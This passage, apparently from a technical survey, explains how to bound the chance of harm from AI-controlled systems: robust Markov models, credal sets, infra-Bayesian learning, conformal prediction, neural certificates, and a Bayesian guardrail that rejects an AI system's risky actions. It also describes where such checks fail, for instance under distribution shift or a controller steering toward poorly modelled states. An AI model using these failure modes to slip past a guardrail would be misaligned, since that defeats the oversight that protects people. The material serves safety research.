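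For example, a system might have only one available action, which causes harm with a probability between 1% and 5% at each step. The worst case is 5% at every step, so the equation becomes *V*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95 × *V*ₙ, and the chance of harm within *n* steps is at most 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The same calculation with 1% shows that the chance is at least 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Lowest chance of harm | Highest chance of harm |
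|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

The bound could still inform a decision about ten steps, but it is vacuous for a hundred. Narrowing the interval would not make this system safe, because even the most favourable model gives a 63% chance of harm over a hundred steps. To keep the hundred-step bound at 5%, engineers would need a system whose chance of harm is at most about 0.05% per step.

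For processes with no fixed end, researchers usually give later steps less weight. The equation then has exactly one solution, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states. But this is an odd choice for safety, because if each step has 1% less weight than the one before, harm 500 steps from now has less than 1% of the weight of harm now.

### When the worst case is impossible

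The worst-case equation uses the most harmful probabilities for each state and action separately. Researchers call a set that allows this *rectangular* because it contains every combination of the separate choices, just as a rectangle contains every pair of coordinates within its limits. In practice, the uncertainties for different states and actions are often linked.

Suppose a patient's body breaks down drugs either quickly or slowly, and nobody knows which. One drug harms 10% of the quick patients and another harms 10% of the slow ones. A patient who takes both faces a 10% risk in either case. But the equation treats the patient as quick for the first drug and slow for the second, which gives 19%. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the assumption of independence can make policies overly conservative.

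Respecting the links makes the computation much harder. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that for general sets, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problems grow. The proof shows that a fast way to compute these worst cases would also give a fast way to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

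A compromise lets the worst case vary independently between states but not between actions in the same state. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), this and full independence are essentially the only structures for which step-by-step calculation works in general.

### Credal sets

Intervals limit each probability separately. A *credal set* can also express links between them, such as "nausea is at least twice as likely as a rash". Kosoy and Pathak (2026) define it in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. Convexity is reasonable because someone who cannot rule out either distribution cannot rule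 out that a coin toss decides between them. Including mixtures also leaves the worst case unchanged, because a mixture's expected value is an average of the two original expected values and so is never below the smaller one.

An action's *lower expectation* is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. Under the *maximin* rule, an agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Suppose that one treatment has a 1–5% probability of causing harm and another has a 3–4% probability. If they are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the second, because its worst-case probability of harm is 4% rather than 5%. Someone who suspects that the first treatment's true probability is near 1% will disagree, but a credal set cannot express that suspicion.

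Ammann lists the move from ordinary probabilistic models to imprecise ones like these among the aims of the Safeguarded AI programme.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A learner that weighs hypotheses by the evidence can become almost certain of a false one if none of them is true. Suppose it considers only two possible failure rates for a machine, 1% of days and 10% of days, and gives them equal odds, but the machine actually fails on 3% of days. After 1,000 days with 30 failures, the learner puts the odds at about 14 billion to one in favour of 1%, which is a third of the true rate.

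The usual proofs that such learners succeed therefore assume *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is among those the learner considers. This is hard to arrange when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it, and if Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

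*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, weakens the realizability assumption by letting each hypothesis be a set of possible models. For example, the hypothesis "The machine fails on between 1% and 5% of days" is true if the rate is 3%, and it remains true if the rate varies within those limits. Some hypothesis in the learner's class must still be true, even if it is vague. The learner decides by maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected outcome over the set.

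A maximin learner, which chooses the option with the best worst case, can undermine its own plans when it learns something. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and someone draws a ball. Bet A pays a dollar if the ball is red or yellow, and bet B pays a dollar if it is black or yellow. B wins with probability two thirds, while A's probability of winning could be as low as one third (if there are no yellow balls), so the learner picks B.

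It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it discards the yellow cases, the learner switches to A, because there may be no black balls and B would then be worthless. But a learner that always switches here has in effect taken bet A from the start, giving up a certain two-thirds chance of winning for a chance that could be as low as one third.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, it adds the value of the ruled-out branches to each member of the set as a fixed amount. For example, a mix with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, and B would have won on all of them. With this value included, B is still worth two thirds for every mix, so the learner keeps to its plan.

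Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working proof of concept. Their agent handles only problems where each decision stands alone and has finitely many outcomes. In a test environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. *Regret* is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the best strategy from the start.

Kosoy and Pathak work in a broader setting and prove a bound. Before the first round, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis, which assigns a credal set to every action. In each round the learner picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution from that action's set, and the learner sees the outcome. After *T* rounds, the regret is

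*R*(*T*) = *T* × *V*\* − expected total reward

where *V*\* is the reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. For a class of problems with linear structure, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly as √*T*. The average loss per round therefore shrinks by a factor of about ten when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. They also show that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard, so efficient infra-Bayesian learning is still a long way from medicine or economics.

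### Why a proof about a simple model carries over

A proof about any of these models applies to the real system only if the model is a sound abstraction of it. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let *X* be the set of detailed states, and let *f* give the possible next states from each one. Let *A* and *g* be the same for the simplified model. A relation α links each detailed state to the simplified states that represent it. The abstraction is sound if

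*f* ; α ⪯ α ; *g*

The semicolon means that the step before it happens first, then the step after it. To the left of ⪯, the real system takes a step and someone then describes the result in simplified terms. To the right, someone describes the starting state in simplified terms and the simplified model then takes a step. ⪯ means that everything possible on its left is also possible on its right.

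The proof that safety carries over is short if we leave probabilities aside. Suppose the real system could pass through states *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and *x*ₙ is harmful.

- Choose a simplified state *a*ₙ that represents *x*ₙ. The engineers have marked it as harmful, as they must for every simplified state that represents a harmful one.
- By the condition, some state *a*ₙ₋₁ represents *x*ₙ₋₁ and can turn into *a*ₙ.
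- Repeating this step leads back to a state *a*₀ that represents the starting point *x*₀.

If the real system has a path from the start to harm, the simplified model therefore has one too. So if a verifier has proved that the simplified model has no such path, the real system has none either.

Intervals can also account for detail that a model leaves out. Suppose a drone hovers in gusty wind, and engineers divide the air into cubes ten metres wide. The chance that a gust blows the drone into a building might be 1% from the middle of one cube and 5% from its edge. A model that records only which cube the drone is in can give the chance as 1–5%. This interval comes from discarded detail, not from ignorance about the wind, so engineers can shrink it by using smaller cubes. But halving the width of the cubes multiplies their number by eight. Suilen and colleagues describe many uses of this method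 in control engineering.

### Joining strong models to weak ones

Engineers can model different parts of a system at different levels of detail. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they verify each component separately, under stated assumptions about its inputs. Capucci and Myers (2026) give a general mathematical account of this method in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*.

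A component has a state *s*. It receives an input *i*, moves to a new state *u*(*s*, *i*) and shows an output *v*(*s*). The engineers choose a condition φ for safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs. They then prove two implications:

- If *s* satisfies φ and *i* satisfies α, then *u*(*s*, *i*) satisfies φ.
- If *s* satisfies φ, then *v*(*s*) satisfies γ.

The first makes φ an invariant, like the inequality for the vehicle, but only while the inputs are as assumed.

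To join components, the engineers must show that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. They must also show that these guarantees imply the guarantee they want for the whole system. Two components can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because each output depends only on the current state. If all components start in safe states, their outputs meet the guarantees, so their inputs meet the assumptions and their next states are safe too. The same argument then applies at every later step.

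In the example of the vehicle and the bystanders, the sensor's contract is to immediately report anyone who crosses the line, assuming clear air. The brakes' contract is to stop the vehicle within two seconds of a report, assuming a dry track and a speed of at most 16 metres per second. The model of the people contains only their top speed. Engineers can analyse the sensor down to its circuits without learning anything more about people. They can also replace the brakes later without repeating the rest of the proof, provided the new ones meet the same contract.

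Capucci and Myers prove a second rule that converts a certificate for a coarse model of a component into one for a detailed model. Their framework also covers random and nondeterministic components, but they leave practical tools to future work.

Now suppose someone crosses the line on an electric scooter at 6 metres per second. The scooter reaches the track after one second, when the vehicle is still moving at 8 metres per second (29 kilometres an hour). The sensor and the brakes both met their contracts, but the assumption about people is false, so the theorem about the whole system no longer rules out a collision.

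A broken assumption can also disable other components' guarantees. *Pacti* (2023) sets out the standard definition, under which a component has to meet its guarantee only while its assumptions hold. In fog, for example, the sensor may fail to report a person, and the brakes' contract doesn't require them to stop the vehicle without a report.

The weakest model limits the strength of the whole guarantee. Suppose the sensor or the brakes fail on at most one trip in a million, and someone moves faster than the model allows on at most 5% of trips. The bound on the chance of a collision is then just over 5% per trip, and better brakes would hardly lower it. A strong model of the machinery is still worth having, because it lets engineers concentrate on the 5% figure.

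### How wide should the set be?

The main objection to model sets is that if a set is wide enough to contain the true model, almost no useful action is safe under every model in it. People can run faster than 3 metres per second, and on a city street they stand much closer than six metres to the traffic. The table shows the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time.

| Assumed top speed of a person | Line 6 metres from the track | Line 1 metre from the track |
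|---|---|---|
| 3 metres per second (a jog) | 58 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 6 metres per second (a fast run) | 29 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 12.5 metres per second (faster than any sprinter) | 14 km/h | 2 km/h |

The vehicle would have to pass people more slowly than they walk to be safe against everything they could physically do. Human drivers go much faster because they trust people not to run into the road. The problem can be worse in medicine, where no option can be proved safe if the set includes some models in which a treatment kills the patient and others in which the untreated illness does.

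Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a narrower set. One is to build it from data, for example by putting a confidence interval around each measured probability. Whenever the set contains the true model, the controller does at least as well as its worst-case value. So the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model, a result Grand-Clément includes as an exercise. An engineer who is 95% confident in the set can therefore be 95% confident in the guarantee. Justifying confidence in the set is a separate problem, and it is hard in domains where conditions change.

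If people know roughly how likely the different models are, they can leave out the least likely ones. Suilen and colleagues use the example of flying a drone in uncertain weather, where historical records give a distribution over conditions. Engineers might require the flight to be safe across 99% of that distribution. If the operator can check the weather before take-off, the set of models for that day can be smaller still. This approach works for weather but not for attackers, who would deliberately target the excluded 1%.

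Modellers can also remove impossible combinations, such as a patient who breaks down drugs both quickly and slowly. This makes the guarantee less pessimistic without excluding anything that could happen, so it is the most attractive option where people understand how the uncertain quantities are related. However, it makes the computation harder and can weaken what researchers can prove about the result. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that its method has a worse regret bound for such sets.

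Finally, the system can learn which models to discard. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but nobody knows which. A controller that never learns can guarantee only a 50% chance of the good state each time. A controller that tries one action at random, then repeats it or switches depending on the result, reaches the good state every time after the first.

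The introductory algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak's paper can also cause harm on its first try. It starts with a narrow estimate of what each action can lead to, acts on the worst case within that estimate, and widens the estimate when the observed average falls outside it. This keeps regret low over many rounds, but the learner finds out about a harmful outcome by causing it. When a mistake can't be undone, as with a drug that might kill, the estimate has to be wide enough to include the harmful outcome before the system first acts.

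Engineers can sometimes change the environment instead of the model. A fence along the track would ensure that nobody reaches it within two seconds, and the vehicle could then travel at 58 kilometres an hour. Engineers cannot restrict a patient's metabolism or a market in the same way. In those domains, a modeller who wants a useful guarantee has to exclude some possible but unlikely behaviours, which requires judging how likely they are.

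## Learning a model from data and bounding its error

Engineers can build a safety guarantee for a system without knowing its equations if they can run it many times and measure how often it behaves unusually. They train a model to predict what the system will do, use further runs to bound the model's error, enlarge each predicted state by that bound, and check that the enlarged set contains nothing harmful. The hard part is bounding the error, because errors in past runs don't automatically limit the error in the next one.

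### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* bounds the error without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution. Suppose the vehicle's operator has laid a new surface and nobody knows how well the brakes grip it. The engineers brake from many different speeds and fit a formula that predicts the stopping distance. They then calibrate it:

1. They make 99 more runs, which they keep out of the fitting.
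2. For each run, they record how much further the vehicle travelled than the formula predicted.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 3 metres.
4. They program the controller to brake 3 metres earlier than the formula suggests.

The next run has at least a 90% chance of stopping in time. When its error is sorted in with the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in one of the first 90, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general, with *n* calibration runs and an allowed failure rate α, the engineers take the error in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor formula makes the margin larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

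The argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but 99 runs in June and one in January are not, because the January run is more likely to have a large error.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration runs and a target of 95%, there is a 43.6% chance that the margin covers less than 95% of future runs. To fix this, they take a larger error from the sorted list. With 59 runs, for example, they take the largest. If that margin covered less than 95% of future runs, all 59 calibration errors would have fallen within a range with a probability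 below 95%. The chance of this is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the margin covers at least 95% of future runs.

### From one prediction to a whole run

Suppose a drone must avoid buildings during its whole flight. A model predicts its position at each of the next 20 seconds, and the engineers surround each predicted position with a ball whose radius is the error bound. If no ball touches a building and all 20 bounds hold at once, the drone is safe at those 20 moments. This kind of check, which covers every state a system might reach, is called *reachability analysis*.

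The simplest way to combine the bounds, called a *union bound*, is to add up their chances of failure, as in the earlier bound of *n* times ε. To keep the total at 10%, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.5%, so each ball needs 99.5% coverage. With 99 calibration runs, the rule requires the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist. The engineers need at least 199 runs, and with exactly 199 they must use the largest error at each step, so one unusual gust can determine the size of a ball.

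Huang and colleagues avoid this by giving each run a single score. They divide the error at each step by its typical size at that step and take the largest result. If a new run's score is below the threshold, all its errors are within bounds. The number of runs needed no longer depends on the flight's length, and 99 are again enough for 90%.

The balls cover most runs, but not necessarily every position the drone could reach. A run in which a rare gust blows the drone into a wall can fall outside the balls without contradicting the guarantee. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) treats the two kinds of coverage as separate goals and studies what else must be true of a system for one to imply the other.

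### Seven simulated systems

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to train controllers as well as to check them. Its method, ReCORS, trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, with extra weight on the quantities that matter for safety. At the same time, it trains a controller to earn a high reward, keep the error bounds small, and keep the predictions, enlarged by those bounds, out of harmful states. Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it step by step.

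Once training is over, they calibrate the error bounds on 1,000 runs with an allowed failure rate of 10%. They then draw 2,000 new starting states and count how many pass, meaning that the enlarged predictions from that state contain no harm. Their theorem gives

probability of a safe run ≥ ( *V*/*N* − √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*) ) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where *V* of the *N* starting states pass, α is the allowed failure rate, and δ is the chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. The square root allows for sampling error. With *N* = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.03, so even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

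The theorem assumes that the error bounds hold with at least 90% probability from *every* starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starting states. The bounds could hold nearly always from most states and never from a few. Average coverage is still enough for a similar result, because the probability that a state passes and its error bounds hold is at least the share of states that pass minus 10 percentage points. This result is only slightly weaker when nearly all states pass. If 97% pass, the probability is at least 87%, compared with 87.3% under the stronger assumption, which allows multiplying 97% by 0.9. If half pass, it is at least 40% instead of 45%.

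The seven tests, all simulated, were balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane, flying a drone in two dimensions (with two versions of the safety rule) and in three, driving a car to a goal, and making a two-legged figure run. Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five methods that train controllers to respect safety limits: PPOLag, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. On the cart, the pole had to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. None of the five methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while ReCORS kept a high one for at least 50 steps (two and a half seconds).

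RESPO and CRPO matched ReCORS on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to hover in place. In the running task, PPOLag and CRPO earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker guarantees. The comparison somewhat favours ReCORS, since only it trained its controllers to pass this particular check, and a controller can be safe and still have a low proved bound. In tests that ran far longer than the proofs cover, ReCORS controllers also rarely broke the safety rules. The most important open problem, according to Ma and colleagues, is the assumption that the controller can observe the state perfectly.

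### Bounds that hold at every state

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a known result that turns the uncertainty into an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every state and action *z* at once, however much data the system has gathered:

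| prediction(*z*) − truth(*z*) | ≤ β × σ(*z*), with β = *B* + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(*d*/δ)))

Here σ is the model's uncertainty, *d* is the number of state variables, γ measures how much the model could learn from the data, and *B* is a limit on how rough the true function is. With *B* = 2, γ = 10, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 7.5, whereas an ordinary 95% interval for a single prediction extends only about two standard deviations.

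The wider margin lets the bound hold even when the runs are not exchangeable, so the system can choose each experiment based on the earlier ones. But somebody has to supply *B*. A vehicle that brakes well at the 10-metre and 20-metre marks could still meet a patch of ice at 15 metres, and only an assumption about smoothness rules that out. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) acknowledges that the worst-case error cannot be bounded without some such assumption.

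Data cannot determine *B* either. The function that best fits the data is never rougher than the true one, so its roughness gives a lower limit on *B*, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable upper limit that is not too cautious as an open problem. A common practice is to multiply the fitted function's roughness by a guessed safety factor. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) calls the lack of an upper limit a "severe obstacle" and proposes estimating one from how quickly the model's error shrinks as data accumulate.

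A different approach bounds the *abstraction error*, the gap between the real system and a simpler learned model of it. If the probability of any event at each step differs by at most ε between the two, the probability of any outcome over *n* steps differs by at most *n* times ε. For example, if a verifier proves that the learned model stays safe for 100 steps with probability 99%, and ε is 0.05%, the real system stays safe for those 100 steps with probability at least 94%. Engineers can also include the error in the model as intervals, like those in the worst-case equation. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds such a model from data, so that a probability proved for the model is a lower bound for the real system.

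The calculation requires the error bound ε to hold in every state the system reaches. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the system has explored every state.

| Bound | What it limits | What people must justify |
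|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The error in a new run, on average over runs | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Gaussian process | The error at every state and action | The true function is no rougher than *B* |
| Abstraction error | The difference in probability between model and system | ε holds in every state the system visits |

The tightness of a bound also matters, because a loose bound leaves a controller with fewer actions that it can prove safe. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tried several valid bounds in the same safe-control problem, and the controller's success rate depended on which one it used.

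### Neural certificates

Enlarging predictions at each step gives a guarantee for only a limited time, because the errors accumulate. A certificate can cover all future time, as the vehicle's inequality did, and a trained neural network can serve as a certificate.

For example, a *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles down. It assigns a number to every state, with its lowest value at the resting point, and the number falls along every path the system can take. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to find such functions by alternating between a learner and a checker:

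1. The learner trains a network on sampled states and penalises it wherever the conditions fail.
2. The checker searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. It is usually an SMT solver, a program that looks for a solution to a set of formulas or proves that none exists.
3. If the checker finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again. If the checker proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

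Nobody has to trust the learner. Passing on a million samples proves nothing about the states between them, and the checker covers those too.

Random systems need a different kind of function. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* can prove that a system has at least, say, a 95% probability of reaching a target without first entering a harmful state. The function is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least 20 in every harmful state. Until the system reaches the target or a harmful state, the function's expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a game that favours the house has, for the same reason, at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at 20 and expect to leave with more than one dollar. The steady fall also means that the system must eventually reach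 either the target or a harmful state, so it reaches the target in the remaining cases.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers together with certificates for random systems and met a 95% threshold in every controller case study. Its method outperformed the previous best but is still limited to five state variables. Scaling to larger systems is a general problem. It also affects the closely related barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters a harmful region. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for these certificates rely heavily on SMT solvers, whose computation time grows exponentially for deep networks. Conformal methods can handle larger systems, such as the 72-dimensional driving task in Ma and colleagues' tests, because they check only sampled starting states over a limited time.

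These checkers normally need the system's equations. If the equations come from data, the checker must confirm the conditions for every next state within the error bound. A Gaussian-process bound suits this because it holds at every state, while a conformal bound may fail at the states the certificate depends on. Abate also describes a version that replaces the solver with statistics on the training samples. It needs no equations, but its guarantee again covers only probable behaviour under the conditions that produced the samples.

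### When conditions change

A conformal guarantee built on summer data doesn't cover winter conditions. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that such guarantees "collapse" under distribution shift. They generate data with a diffusion model (a generative neural network) instead of relying on one fixed training set. They use robust conformal prediction to allow for the gap between the generated data and the real distribution, and demonstrate the method in a simulator.

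*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains that robust conformal prediction assumes the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one and enlarges its error bounds accordingly. If no event's probability has risen by more than 5 percentage points, a margin that covered 95% of runs before still covers at least 90%. This is enough for modest goals, but even with finer calibration, the proven bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 5%. To prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million, engineers would have to know that no harmful event's probability has risen by even one in a million. It is hard to see how they could know this about conditions nobody has observed.

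Often the system itself causes the shift. Engineers may collect data by trying varied inputs and later design a controller that tends to push the system to its limits. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating the error of a model's forecasts instead of the system's positions. If the model is accurate, the errors come mostly from noise, which a new controller doesn't alter. In experiments on two small systems, average coverage stayed above 99% after they changed the controller and the starting states, while sets calibrated directly on the positions lost coverage.

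That remedy fails where the model is wrong, and a controller may steer towards exactly those places. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The training data include none of the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the robot's model predicts that it is safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for the plans that a planner selects. The engineers could recalibrate with the new controller, but they would have to run it many times in the real world before they had any guarantee for it.

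### Harms that the data do not contain

Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of containing no deaths from the drug. A model trained on that trial will probably predict none, and an error margin with 99% coverage can exclude the deaths and still achieve that coverage. Careless data cleaning can also remove the rare events that were recorded. Wang and colleagues warn that removing every statistical outlier can discard the emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians that a driving model most needs to learn from.

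A system that can learn about a danger only by risking it needs some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without it, because nobody can certify even the first action. They assume an initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one controller that is safe for every system within that bound. Their algorithm samples many possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and considers only controllers that would be safe, with a margin, in all of them. Each trial rules out some of the possible dynamics, so the set of permitted controllers grows. However, the algorithm can never reach a good controller that is separated from the initial ones by unsafe ones.

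With high probability, every controller the algorithm tries keeps its *expected* cost below a set limit. This is weaker than keeping every run safe, because 99 harmless runs and one with a cost of 100 average 1. In two simulated tasks, the algorithm respected its limit throughout training, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did not. The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round a pile of tyres without violating the limit. For that test, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and first trained the system on recorded drives.

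A toy car can hit a few tyres while someone records the data for its model, but no failed runs are acceptable with a pathogen that might spread. The initial knowledge about the pathogen therefore has to come from another source.

### Which systems have such guarantees

So far, these guarantees mostly cover simulated or low-dimensional machines that engineers can restart and run again under similar conditions, and there is little evidence from real use. Wang and colleagues' survey, which cites 163 works, covers robots that handle objects, vehicles that navigate and groups of interacting agents. None of the evaluation resources they examined combines measurements of the model's internal accuracy, its ranking of alternative plans, the resulting physical harm, the speed of intervention and the effects of software updates. They also found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence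 about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen based on that confidence. They caution that results from robot coordination do not apply to settings involving people without explicit assumptions about human behaviour.

Medicine could have a limited version of this guarantee. If a hospital's next patients resemble its last thousand, and doctors keep treating them the same way, conformal prediction can give intervals for their recovery times that hold on average. The guarantee no longer holds once an AI system starts choosing different treatments. Even this limited guarantee isn't available for a national economy, because nobody can run the economy 99 times from the same starting point, and each year's policies and expectations change the system that produces the next year's data.

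## Bounding the chance of harm when the true theory is unknown

Even if nobody dies in a drug trial, its records can fit many theories, including some that predict deaths among later patients. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping all the theories that fit the data and judging each action by a plausible one that predicts a lot of harm. They want to use this method in a *guardrail*, a component that rejects any action an AI system proposes if the chance of harm might be too high.

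They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. But if the committee uses the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, the true chance can be no higher than that.

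Real theories differ in credibility, so each has a weight. A theory's *prior* is its weight before we see any data, and its *posterior* is its weight afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory. The weights always add up to 1.

Suppose that theories with 99% of the posterior probability put an action's chance of harm at 0.1%, while a single theory with the other 1% puts it at 90%. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail that uses the average and rejects anything above 5% would approve the action, even though the chance of harm is 90% if the single theory is true.

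For any action, some theory predicts disaster, so a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted disaster would block every action. The guardrail has to exclude the least plausible theories without excluding the true one.

### Independent observations

In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate, and from some point on it is higher than any other theory's. Bengio and colleagues call this *true theory dominance*. Suppose a machine fails on 1% of days, but the rate is 10% under a rival theory. Each day multiplies the odds of the true theory against the rival by a geometric average of about 1.07, so after 100 days the odds have typically grown more than a thousandfold.

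The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm. The chosen theory's prediction is therefore at least as high as the true chance of harm. In the example, the product is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the alarming theory and at most 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the others, so the guardrail uses the 90% figure.

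However, the guarantee is only asymptotic, like those of the weaker verifiers on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, and nobody knows when the true theory has become the most probable one. The observations of an AI system that acts also aren't independent, because its actions affect what it observes later.

### When actions affect the data

For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result, but it holds from the start rather than only after some unknown time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability.

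The proof follows the quantity 1/*p*, where *p* is the true theory's current posterior. Let *T*(*z*) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation *z*, and let *M*(*z*) be the average probability that all the theories give it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule turns *p* into *p*′ = *p* × *T*(*z*)/*M*(*z*). Since *z* really does occur with probability *T*(*z*), the expected value of 1/*p*′ is

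Σ *T*(*z*) × (1/*p*) × *M*(*z*)/*T*(*z*) = (1/*p*) × Σ *M*(*z*) ≤ 1/*p*

The sum runs over every observation that is possible under the true theory, and the probabilities *M*(*z*) can't add up to more than 1, so 1/*p* never rises on average. The same was true of the earlier gambler's money, which had at most a 5% chance of ever growing from one dollar to 20. Likewise, by Ville's inequality, the chance that 1/*p* ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. When 1/*p* grows by that factor, *p* has shrunk to δ times its starting value, the prior.

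The proof does not require independence, because *T* and *M* can depend on everything that has happened so far. The result also covers all times at once, so the guarantee still holds if an operator consults the guardrail at every step.

For example, if the true theory's prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the floor is 0.005, or 0.5%. If a guardrail considers every theory with a posterior of at least 0.5%, then with 95% probability the theories it considers will always include the true one. At most 200 theories can meet that threshold at any time. The alarming theory in the earlier example has a posterior of 1%, so its predicted 90% chance of harm blocks the action. A single observation could push it below the floor if that observation were slightly more than twice as likely under the other theories.

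Bengio and colleagues use a slightly larger set. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest chance predicted by any theory in the set. They also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest value of posterior × predicted harm by the floor. In the example this gives 0.009/0.005, or 180%, which is vacuous.

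The floor can't be raised in general. Suppose a rival theory assigns probability 1 to the first observation being a 1, the true theory assigns this a probability of only δ, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. With probability δ, the first observation is a 1 and wrongly shifts the learner toward the rival theory, and no later data will correct the mistake.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had a random selection of ten possible features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward, and an action's average reward was the number of those features it had. Individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent was given each action's features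 but not the hidden list, so it started with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible list.

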